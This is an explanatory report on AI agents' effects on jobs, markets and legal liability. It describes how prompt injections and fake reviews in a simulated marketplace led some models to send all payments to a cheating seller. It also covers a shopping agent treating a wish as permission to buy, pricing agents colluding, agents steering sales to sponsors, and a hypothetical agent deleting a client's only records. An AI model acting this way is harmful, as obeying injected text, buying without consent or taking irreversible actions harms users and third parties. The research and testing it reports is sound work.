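Agents can reduce the demand for programmers even if programmers don't use them, because an accountant, for example, can now get a program without asking the software department. People who know their field also seem to have more success with agents, but this is less certain. In Anthropic's study, a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

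### From more code to fewer jobs

When an agent writes some of a salaried programmer's code, the employer saves money on salaries only if it can combine the remaining work into fewer jobs. Suppose that ten programmers spend 40% of their time writing code and an agent does half of that coding. This frees up time equal to two full-time jobs, and the employer can cut two positions if eight people can do all the remaining work, including design, review and meetings. A firm with only one programmer would probably still need that person.

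*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer and colleagues, provides the best evidence on this fourth premise. It combines records from more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with data on their AI use. Commits, which are saved changes to a program, rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers also used interactive agents, and by 180% once they used autonomous agents as well. Autonomous agents thus increased commits by about 17% over the other tools combined, much less than the 71% increase from adding interactive agents to autocomplete.

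The gains were also smaller for finished products. Commits increased by 180%, but projects increased by only 50%. According to MIT Sloan, this is because people still have to review changes and launch the software.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. The standard economic formula with this elasticity shows how strict the limit can be. If the two inputs have equal weight, then:

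```
output = (0.5 · AI^(−3) + 0.5 · human^(−3))^(−1/3)
```

If AI and human effort both start at one unit, increasing AI effort by 180% raises output by only 24%. Unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26%, because people would still have to do their part. The calculation assumes that AI and human effort have equal weight, and the estimate describes recent tools. An agent that could also review and release software reliably would raise the limit.

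The fifth premise is about demand. If eight people can now produce the same software as the team of ten, the team keeps all ten jobs only if customers want 25% more software. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, dismisses talk of AI reducing jobs as "complete nonsense" and expects AI to expand the demand for labour, an expectation from which his company profits. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces but no increase in total use. This suggests that consumer demand has not kept up, although such data do not cover the software that many programmers write for their own employers.

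Theory allows very different outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, a San Francisco Fed paper, presents a model with three possible outcomes: no AI, some AI with higher unemployment, and unlimited growth with little effect on employment. When the model uses figures for the US economy, the second outcome more than triples productivity and eliminates 23% of jobs in the long run, half of them within five years. Plausible changes to the assumptions could produce a different outcome, so this result is more an illustration of what is possible than a forecast.

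### The employment record so far

The newest official figures show a weak job market but no mass unemployment. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year. One economist described the economy as near full employment, while another called the report "shockingly weak". It is hard to judge AI's effect from these totals. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and government 12,000, for example, while private employment as a whole grew slightly.

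The change is clearer in white-collar work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would imply. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers who made the estimate caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

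Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly payroll records up to June 2026 to study young workers. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million employees of firms that stayed in the data throughout. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other group (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

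Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment did not collapse. The gap came from reduced hiring, since young people in exposed jobs were no more likely than others to leave or lose them. It was concentrated in occupations where people used Claude to do work for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly used it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace the easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring juniors, as the delegation formula would also predict.

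Tucker's Census Bureau paper, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), used government records and found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the industries most exposed to AI fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Household survey data used by the Dallas Fed show some decline for young workers in exposed occupations, but little sign of widespread disruption. Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022 because people in them take longer to find new work.

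Other researchers find little or no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard matched a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found that adopting AI had almost no effect on hours or earnings, according to Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*. Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of American occupations was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The Lab's October 2026 analysis still found no clear sign of an effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

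Fairlie and Wu checked whether the graduates of 2026 had unusual trouble finding work. They compared unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August with unemployment in earlier summers, among older graduates and among young people without a degree. They found no significant rise, even when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking.

### Why the studies disagree

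Part of the disagreement comes from which workers the researchers study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so a large fall in their employment hardly changes the total. Employment across all occupations can therefore be stable even when the job market for junior programmers is bad.

Studies also differ in the outcome they measure. When a graduate who wanted to write software works in a café instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower, but unemployment is no higher. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore find a large gap in employment while Fairlie and Wu find no rise in unemployment. Studies that measure the same outcome can also conflict. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites a 2025 study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag in which unemployment rose less in exposed occupations, the opposite of Kaymak's result. Kaymak's data extend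 later, and the two studies may also measure exposure differently.

The payroll records cover enough workers to follow narrow groups, but they come from one payroll company's clients. The sample has too many large firms and occupations exposed to AI, and it leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period. The household survey represents the whole population but has few people in each combination of age and occupation, so it can miss a moderate change.

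The hardest disagreement is over the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject AI as the most plausible explanation, and Brookings reports their finding that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by adjusting for other differences between occupations. The table shows how far employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind the least exposed fifth:

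| Adjusted for | Gap in growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Working from home | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not statistically significant |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap here, and it kept widening long after they had peaked. Tucker estimates that changes in monetary policy might account for up to a quarter of the relative decline, which would weaken the case for AI as the cause. Education explains about half. Demand for graduates may have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI does many of the tasks that graduates do, so adjusting for education could hide part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have shown causation.

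AI is also unlikely to explain the whole slowdown. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) reports that the chances of finding a job fell most for workers with steady careers in occupations highly exposed to AI, but that less exposed workers accounted for about half of the total decline since mid-2023.

None of these studies isolates the effect of agents. The gap for young workers, now 19%, was already 15% by the same measure in July 2025, before agents were common in most offices. Most of the gap must therefore come from chatbots, from employers' expectations about AI, or from something unrelated to AI. The widening since then is consistent with an effect from agents, but any cause that persisted would also produce it.

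### What governments could do

The evidence fits slower hiring of young people better than mass layoffs, and it is uncertain how much of the slowdown is due to AI. Policies that would help whatever the cause are therefore safer than those that would help only if AI is the cause.

In Anthropic's data, most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users, so a fairly short training course might provide much of the benefit. However, the data are about knowledge of a field such as accounting, and people often acquire that knowledge in junior jobs. Training also does not create openings, so if employers hire fewer juniors, better-qualified applicants will mostly compete for the same jobs. A government could instead pay part of the wage in a first job. This would encourage hiring directly, but some of the money would go to employers who would have hired the person anyway.

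Income support helps people regardless of why they are out of work, and it can arrive faster than new jobs. But unemployment insurance usually requires previous employment, so it misses graduates who never got a first job. Automatic triggers for extra support save time in a crisis. In June, Anthropic published a policy framework with three tiers linked to the unemployment rate, according to Digital Applied (2026), which points out that the company has an interest in the matter. But a trigger based on unemployment alone could have missed November's weak job market, because the unemployment rate fell while jobs disappeared. Hiring rates for young workers would give an earlier warning, though they also fall in ordinary downturns.

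Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argues that governments should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. A tight job market gives workers more choice and better pay, and these services have unmet needs. But a junior analyst may not be suited to care work or willing to do it, and the plan depends on revenue that may arrive after the job losses. Central banks may not be able to offset those losses. Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook has warned, according to Market Realist, that the Fed might be unable to respond to unemployment caused by AI without risking higher inflation.

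A tax on the use of agents could raise money for such programmes and slow the replacement of workers, but the delegation formula suggests that it would do more to raise money than to slow replacement. If the tax doubled the price of each attempt by the bookkeeping agent from 10 to 20 euros, the required success rate would rise only from 25% to 30%, so most owners with a good agent would pay the tax and keep using it. The tax would also apply to agents that help people keep their jobs, and officials would have to decide which software counts as an agent. A tax on profits would not require that decision and would reach the gains wherever they appear, but it would not make hiring a person any more attractive. In the San Francisco Fed model, markets can settle on an inefficient amount of AI, which supports some intervention but does not show which tax would help.

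Better data would help governments choose between these options. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that public surveys either do not record the necessary details or are too small to follow young workers in particular occupations. They now publish their own indicators, but these depend on a private company's records. Statistical offices could link payroll records to surveys of firms that ask whether agents complete tasks alone or help employees, and how much checking the work needs. This would be cheap compared with a jobs programme, although it would add paperwork for firms and require strict protection of workers' records. The linked data would not by itself show whether agents caused changes in employment, because firms that adopt agents may already differ from those that do not. The need for better data is also a weak reason to delay support that would be useful in any downturn, since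 data does not help people who need work now.

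## Agents that buy, sell and negotiate

Agents could also change how people use markets. Using a market takes effort as well as money. A household that wants cheaper home insurance has to find insurers, request quotes, compare terms, perhaps bargain, and later check that the insurer keeps its promises. Economists call this effort a transaction cost. In 1937 Ronald Coase used transaction costs to explain why firms exist. An employer who needs the same work every day saves effort by hiring someone instead of finding a supplier and bargaining each time.

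Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that agents could do most of this work at very low cost. People would use them to make better choices, or choices that are no better but take far less effort. One of the five economists works for Amazon, which runs the kind of platform agents might bypass.

### What happens when searching becomes cheap

In a simple example, quotes for the same insurance are spread evenly between 400 and 600 euros, and a household decides in advance how many to request. With *n* quotes:

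```
expected lowest price     = 400 + 200 / (n + 1)
saving from the nth quote = 200 / (n · (n + 1))
```

Each further quote saves less than the last, so the household should stop collecting quotes when the next one would save less than it costs to get. The table uses invented figures. It assumes that getting a quote costs 5 euros' worth of time when a person does it and 5 cents when an agent does, and that the insurer spends 2 euros preparing each quote.

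| | Person | Agent | Agent, if insurers charge 2 euros per quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes worth requesting | 5 | 62 | 9 |
| Expected lowest price | 433 euros | 403 euros | 420 euros |
| Household's total cost | 458 euros | 406 euros | 438 euros |
| Insurers' cost of preparing the quotes | 10 euros | 124 euros | 18 euros, which the fee covers |

The agent saves the household 52 euros but costs the insurers an extra 114. The insurers would have to raise their prices, so households could end up worse off even though it made sense for each of them to use an agent. Economists call this congestion. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of hiring, where AI makes it easy to send tailored applications and employers then struggle to identify the right candidate. Congestion matters less if software can answer requests for almost nothing.

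A fee for each request reduces the problem. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, already lets their owners charge automated visitors.

Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt AI agents first in markets where they already pay an intermediary, such as an estate agent or headhunter, or where a platform such as Airbnb matches the two sides. Someone who buys a home once a decade, for example, faces professionals who negotiate all the time. Selling a home should be easier for an AI agent than buying one, because a seller mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer also cares about schools, commuting, layout and other things that are hard to put into an instruction.

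Easier searching does not guarantee low prices. Price differences between sellers have largely survived the internet, which many economists expected to eliminate them. Firms can respond to better searching by making their prices harder to compare, and agents that match people with products more precisely may let sellers charge more. Some people also enjoy errands. The slides for the paper, by Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025), cite Kurt Vonnegut's essay on buying envelopes as a counterexample to the idea that shopping is only a chore.

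### One purchase, from instruction to payment

A person tells an agent: "Get me a quiet washing machine for under 500 euros, delivered by Friday." The shop, the bank and the person need different assurances along the way:

| Step | What the agent does | What someone needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the instruction | **Consent:** does "get me" mean buy, or suggest? |
| 2 | Compares listings on several sites | **Identity:** a site may want to know that its visitor is an agent, and whose |
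| 3 | Logs in to the person's account | **Identity and authority:** is this the customer's agent or a thief's? |
| 4 | Puts a 460-euro machine in the basket | **Consent:** does this machine fit the instruction? |
| 5 | Pays | **Proof of authority:** did the person allow this payment? |
| 6 | Reports the purchase | A record, in case the person disputes it |

An agent can easily treat a wish as permission. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem in which a shopping agent was instructed that stopping at a recommendation meant it had not completed its task. A second, cheaper model received only the shopper's stated concern and the product information, so that instruction could not push it towards buying. If the second model judged this information insufficient to justify a purchase, the software made the agent stop and ask for confirmation.

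For step 5, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses "mandates", which are cryptographically signed digital statements of permission. The person could give the agent a password and a card number instead, but these wouldn't show what the person agreed to. A mandate can cover one basket at one price, or set limits for a purchase the agent makes while the person is away. If anyone changes the text afterwards, the signature no longer matches. A shop could therefore show that its customer had allowed a payment of up to 500 euros, but not that the customer would have liked this machine.

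*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) reports that Google developed the AP2 protocol with over 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. This shows that the payments industry is interested, but not how many purchases use the protocol. A year later, at least one major agent, Muse, which Meta launched in September 2026, was still shopping through ordinary web pages. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaint that Muse browsed Amazon's shop without identifying itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords because they go into secure storage.

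### What agents choose in experiments

Magentic Marketplace is a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built, with agents on both sides. In its larger version, 100 customer agents look for a meal or a building contractor among 300 business agents. A customer agent has to ask about prices and details such as parking, then choose an offer and pay. Its score depends on what the order is worth to the customer:

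```
gain = value × fit − price
```

The fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price. If a meal costs 12 dollars on average, buying one that meets every requirement for 10 dollars brings a gain of 14. Buying a meal for 8 dollars at a restaurant without the requested parking brings a loss of 8.

With ordinary keyword search, the leading commercial models did better than picking the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But going from three search results to 100 made the models' choices worse, reducing the customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

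One cause may be a strong preference for the first offer. Agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepted the third. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from answering faster than from lowering its prices. A harness could reduce this bias by blocking payment until several offers have arrived, though this would cause some delay.

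Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat with fake awards, invented reviews or prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. The prompt injections often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all the payments to the cheating business.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied how agents choose from a page of listings. They built a mock shop that showed eight real products in two rows of four, and randomly varied the order, prices, ratings and labels in 500 layouts for each type of product. They then gave each product *j* a score *U* that best explained the choices:

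```
P(j) = exp(U_j) / (exp(U_1) + ... + exp(U_8))
```

Adding *a* to a product's score multiplies the odds that the agent chooses it by exp(*a*). For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the shop's "Overall Pick" label added 1.897, which multiplies the odds by about 6.7. The table shows how the chance of being chosen changes for a product that starts at 10%. Its first row applies the same formula to the published estimates.

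| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

The labels were random, so the agents favored an endorsement that carried no information about quality. Telling them to ignore position made little difference. The biases persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page, so the same biases could also affect purchases through shopping protocols, such as the one OpenAI announced in September 2025.

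Sellers can exploit such habits. Allouah and colleagues asked an AI model to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but the average gain in market share was 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. The largest gain was almost 24 points. People also favour products near the top of a page or with a badge, and the study had no human comparison group, so it does not show that agents shop worse than people.

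In 2025, Anthropic tested a selling agent with real money. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, where it chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message. Staff talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes at a loss, and the shop lost money overall. The customers were employees who enjoyed testing it, which probably made the losses worse, but a public shop would also attract people looking for weaknesses.

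All these models are now several generations old. In the 2025 tests, newer models followed instructions better and were often harder to manipulate, but some kept their biases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every trick in Magentic Marketplace, yet in some conditions it always accepted the first offer. Neither study covers the models of late 2026, so a company that deploys one of those as a buyer would need to run such tests again.

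### May a shop turn away a customer's agent?

An agent can compare online shops only if it can access their sites. Amazon's case against the search company Perplexity was the first in which a US federal appeals court applied the main anti-hacking law to such agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon told Perplexity to stop this and, when Perplexity refused, sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a district court temporarily banned the assistant from making purchases on Amazon (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*).

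The appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The browser runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages itself. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back, but according to the account before the court, those servers never contact Amazon's. The court therefore held that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool, and that Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws. A court might rule differently on an agent that opened Amazon from its developer's own data centre.

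The ruling leaves much undecided. The judges said that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They did not rule out other claims against Perplexity, and said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

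Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint, which also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate the conditions its customers have accepted. The lawsuit continues in the district court.

Perplexity argues that an assistant acts for the customer. It said Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor" (Customer Experience Dive) and accused it of caring more about showing people advertisements (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). A person may shop on Amazon with a browser that fills in forms, or ask a friend to place the order, so it seems odd to forbid them from using software for the same purpose. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and would benefit from keeping rivals out.

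Amazon replies that a business may decide which intermediaries it works with, as restaurants do with delivery apps. In its 2025 letter to Perplexity, Amazon also complained that Comet hid its identity, put customers' data at risk and left out useful options, such as adding an item to an existing delivery. The comparison with restaurants is imperfect, because a Comet user already has an Amazon account. But that user has also agreed to Amazon's terms, and an agent that handles passwords badly could do damage that Amazon would have to deal with.

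The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, says that if websites could use their terms to exclude any software they disliked, people might break the law without knowing it. But he also says that websites need to be able to keep out hostile visitors, though they tend to claim more of this power than they need.

The hacking ruling did not settle whether agents must identify themselves. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt, which lists automated visitors by name, to tell them which pages to avoid. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, points out that Muse gave no name that Amazon could list.

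The case for making agents identify themselves is stronger than the case for excluding them. A shop that recognises an agent can investigate fraud and ask for proof of authority, and the customer loses little. But identification also makes agents easy to exclude, which gives developers a reason to hide them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well. If large shops block every agent that identifies itself, a duty to identify would mainly protect the shops' own assistants.

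### What agents could do to competition

If many people shop through agents that run on the same few models, one company's update can shift a whole market. In the mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it only about 25% of the time. If agents made half of all purchases and switched from Claude Sonnet 4 to either of the other models, the watch would lose about ten percentage points of the market, even if its price and quality stayed the same. Such a shift is plausible, since one update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from the bottom row to the top.

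Shahidi and colleagues expect the market for agents to become as concentrated as the market for models if providers need to build their own models to succeed. Competition may be stronger if firms can build good agents on other companies' models. But a shopper who switched between two such agents might still encounter the same biases, because both could run on the same model.

Agents may also steer purchases towards whoever pays their maker. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which work for the user across many sites, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A borrowed agent has detailed information about the shop but may favour the shop's own products or fail to mention that a rival is cheaper. A user's own agent may also be biased, because its provider may offer it for free and earn money from advertising. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce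 Could Shape Future Markets* notes that a satisfied user cannot tell whether the agent found the best offer or had a reason to promote sponsored products. The agents in the mock shop penalised products with a visible "Sponsored" label, but secret commissions carry no such label. Regulators could detect this kind of steering by giving an agent the same request many times while varying only which seller pays its maker.

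On the selling side, pricing agents could keep prices high without any agreement between firms. For example, two shops might each earn 1,000 euros a week from the same washing machine at a high price. If one cuts its price, it earns 1,600 euros a week until the other follows, and then both earn 400. If the rival takes four weeks to react, the shop that cut its price earns an extra 2,400 euros in that time, which may be tempting. If the rival's agent reacts within an hour, the extra profit is about 4 euros, so neither shop has much reason to cut its price. Competition law mainly prohibits agreements between firms, and in this case there may be no agreement.

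There is some evidence that pricing software can collude. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020), simple pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep prices high and punish price cuts, without communicating with each other. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that pricing software raised profit margins only where stations had competitors. In places with two stations, margins rose only if both used it. These programs were much simpler than today's agents, but Bansal and colleagues cite research in which pairs of language-model agents also colluded.

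Shopping agents could work against this by sending customers to a cheaper shop within minutes, so that a price cut pays off before the rival reacts. But they would have to choose the cheaper product, and GPT-4.1 failed to do so about 9% of the time when one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper. A shop also gains little by making a better offer if an agent accepts the first one.

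## Who is responsible for what an agent does

An agent that accepts a bad offer costs its own user money, but an agent can also harm someone who never chose to use it. Suppose an employee at a small bakery's accounting firm asks an agent to "tidy the client database and remove duplicates". The agent mistakes the only copy of a folder of the bakery's old invoices for a duplicate and deletes it. The bakery then has to spend 40,000 euros reconstructing its records for a tax audit.

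Four parties had some part in the deletion of the invoices, though none of them chose it. The employee set the objective. The firm, as deployer, let the agent delete files and kept no backup. A software company built the agent and did not make it ask before deleting anything. Another company trained the model. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes the last two as agent providers and model providers, and the difference affects who has to pay.

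A chatbot could only have suggested deleting the folder. The employee would have had to delete it, and a court could then ask whether doing so was careless. An agent deletes the folder itself, so the court has to examine earlier decisions, each of which may have looked reasonable at the time. The think tank interface calls this the "many hands" problem, and adds that when an agent's decisions are unpredictable, it is hard to show that anyone could have prevented the harm.

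### Software cannot take the blame

In most countries, only a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation such as a company, can owe duties, be sued or pay damages. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* concludes that courts must attribute an agent's acts to a legal person, and that the hard part is deciding which one.

The best-known precedent, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a chatbot. A passenger asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot wrote that passengers could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. A tribunal in British Columbia read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission" and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian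 dollars in damages.

The precedent is narrow. It comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts, and it concerns a false statement that a passenger relied on, whereas the bakery never relied on anything the agent wrote. But an accounting firm that blamed its agent would make much the same argument as Air Canada did.

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from pleading in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) justified the bill with cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm, so the bill's supporters had chatbots in mind as well as agents.

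The statute leaves other defences open, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The company that trained the model could still argue that it had no reason to expect an accounting firm to give an agent delete access without a backup. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that the statute does not determine how to divide responsibility among the user, the developer and the system's design.

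### Contracts, including those made by software

The bakery's simplest claim is under its contract with the accounting firm. If the firm promised to keep the records safe, it broke that promise, whether a person or a program deleted them. If the firm promised only to take reasonable care, the bakery has to show that the firm was careless.

The firm can then try to recover the money from the software company, but the terms of service may limit how much it gets. Suppose the firm pays 200 euros a month for the agent and the terms cap the software company's liability at a year's fees. The firm recovers at most 2,400 euros and bears the other 37,600 itself. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes businesses in this position as the "squeezed middle", because they owe their customers more than they can recover from their suppliers.

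An agent can also commit the firm to a new contract. While tidying the database, it might accept an offer of archive storage for 3,000 euros a year. In nearly every US state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did, so the firm could not get out of the contract just because nobody there had read the offer.

One such excuse is mistake, which was at issue in the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led B2C2's trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled the trades. The Court of Appeal upheld the contracts. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew when writing the program. This test works for fixed rules, but nobody writes a rule telling a language model to accept a particular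 storage offer. A court would have to look instead at what the firm knew when it set the agent's objective and permissions.

English law on this point is less settled. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by a senior judge, published a non-binding statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It covers liability under existing contracts, but leaves out how AI systems form new ones, according to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

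### Negligence and what people could foresee

A person can sue for negligence without having a contract with the defendant. In English law, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and thereby caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss. A mistake by the agent does not prove any of these elements. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, observes that AI decision-making, like human decision-making, is inherently imperfect, so some harm will occur however careful people are.

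The accounting firm is the easiest party to hold liable because it is a professional adviser. The taskforce considers professionals likely to be negligent if they fail to check that an AI system suits the task or fail to oversee its output. Giving an untested agent permission to delete the only copy of a client's records probably falls below the standard of care.

The firm might do better in court if an employee had approved the deletion. But people often approve dangerous commands without noticing the danger. If a court accepted any human approval as adequate oversight, it would encourage firms to collect approvals instead of making backups.

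The software company's liability depends more on foreseeability. The taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Much depends on how broadly a court describes the act. Hardly anyone could have foreseen that the agent would mistake this folder for a copy, but any developer could foresee that an agent with delete access might delete the wrong file.

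Osmond and Jego argue that an agent's intermediate steps are not predetermined, which makes them "inherently unforeseeable by the original developer". This narrow view of foreseeability fits negligence law less well than a broader one, because courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen that kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. If unpredictable steps were enough for a defence, developers who understood their products less would be better protected from lawsuits.

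Greater autonomy may make it easier or harder to hold a developer liable. Pinsent Masons reads the taskforce's statement to mean that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable, presumably because fewer people could have prevented the harm. A&O Shearman reports that at higher levels of autonomy, courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable without developing the law further.

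The company that trained the model is the least exposed to liability of the four. The taskforce thinks it is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model, because such a model has so many possible uses. A developer of a narrow application is more exposed, particularly if it has already issued updates to deal with known risks. This could discourage developers from issuing updates, but A&O Shearman expects them to be more afraid of being sued for leaving a known fault in place.

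Another obstacle is that the bakery's loss is purely financial. English courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for such loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. The accounting firm did so when it accepted the bakery's records, but the other two companies may never have heard of the bakery.

The bakery could also find it difficult to prove that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness, because the firm or its supplier holds the record of the agent's run. If a defendant failed to keep records, a court can draw inferences in the bakery's favour. Experts could also rerun the task with a confirmation step added and see how often the folder survives.

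### Product liability

Under product liability law, a claimant may not have to prove carelessness, only that a product was defective and caused the damage. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 creates this kind of liability, known as strict liability, but probably not for pure software. The Act could cover an agent inside a robot, but probably not the accounting firm's agent.

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, proposed changing this in October 2026. Its *Product liability* provisionally proposes that the regime should cover software and AI systems, and that claimants should be able to recover compensation for destroyed or corrupted data. These proposals are not yet law. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final report late that year.

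The EU is further ahead, with a revised Product Liability Directive that covers software, including AI systems and software supplied as an online service. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement it, according to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime*, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after that date. The software company would count as the manufacturer, and the model's developer could be liable as the maker of a defective component. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

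The bakery still gets nothing under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. If the agent had deleted a family's private photographs instead, the family could claim the cost of restoring them. The directive therefore helps consumers who lose data, but not the businesses whose records agents are most likely to handle.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new proposal. For now, a business like the bakery has to rely on each country's own contract and negligence law.

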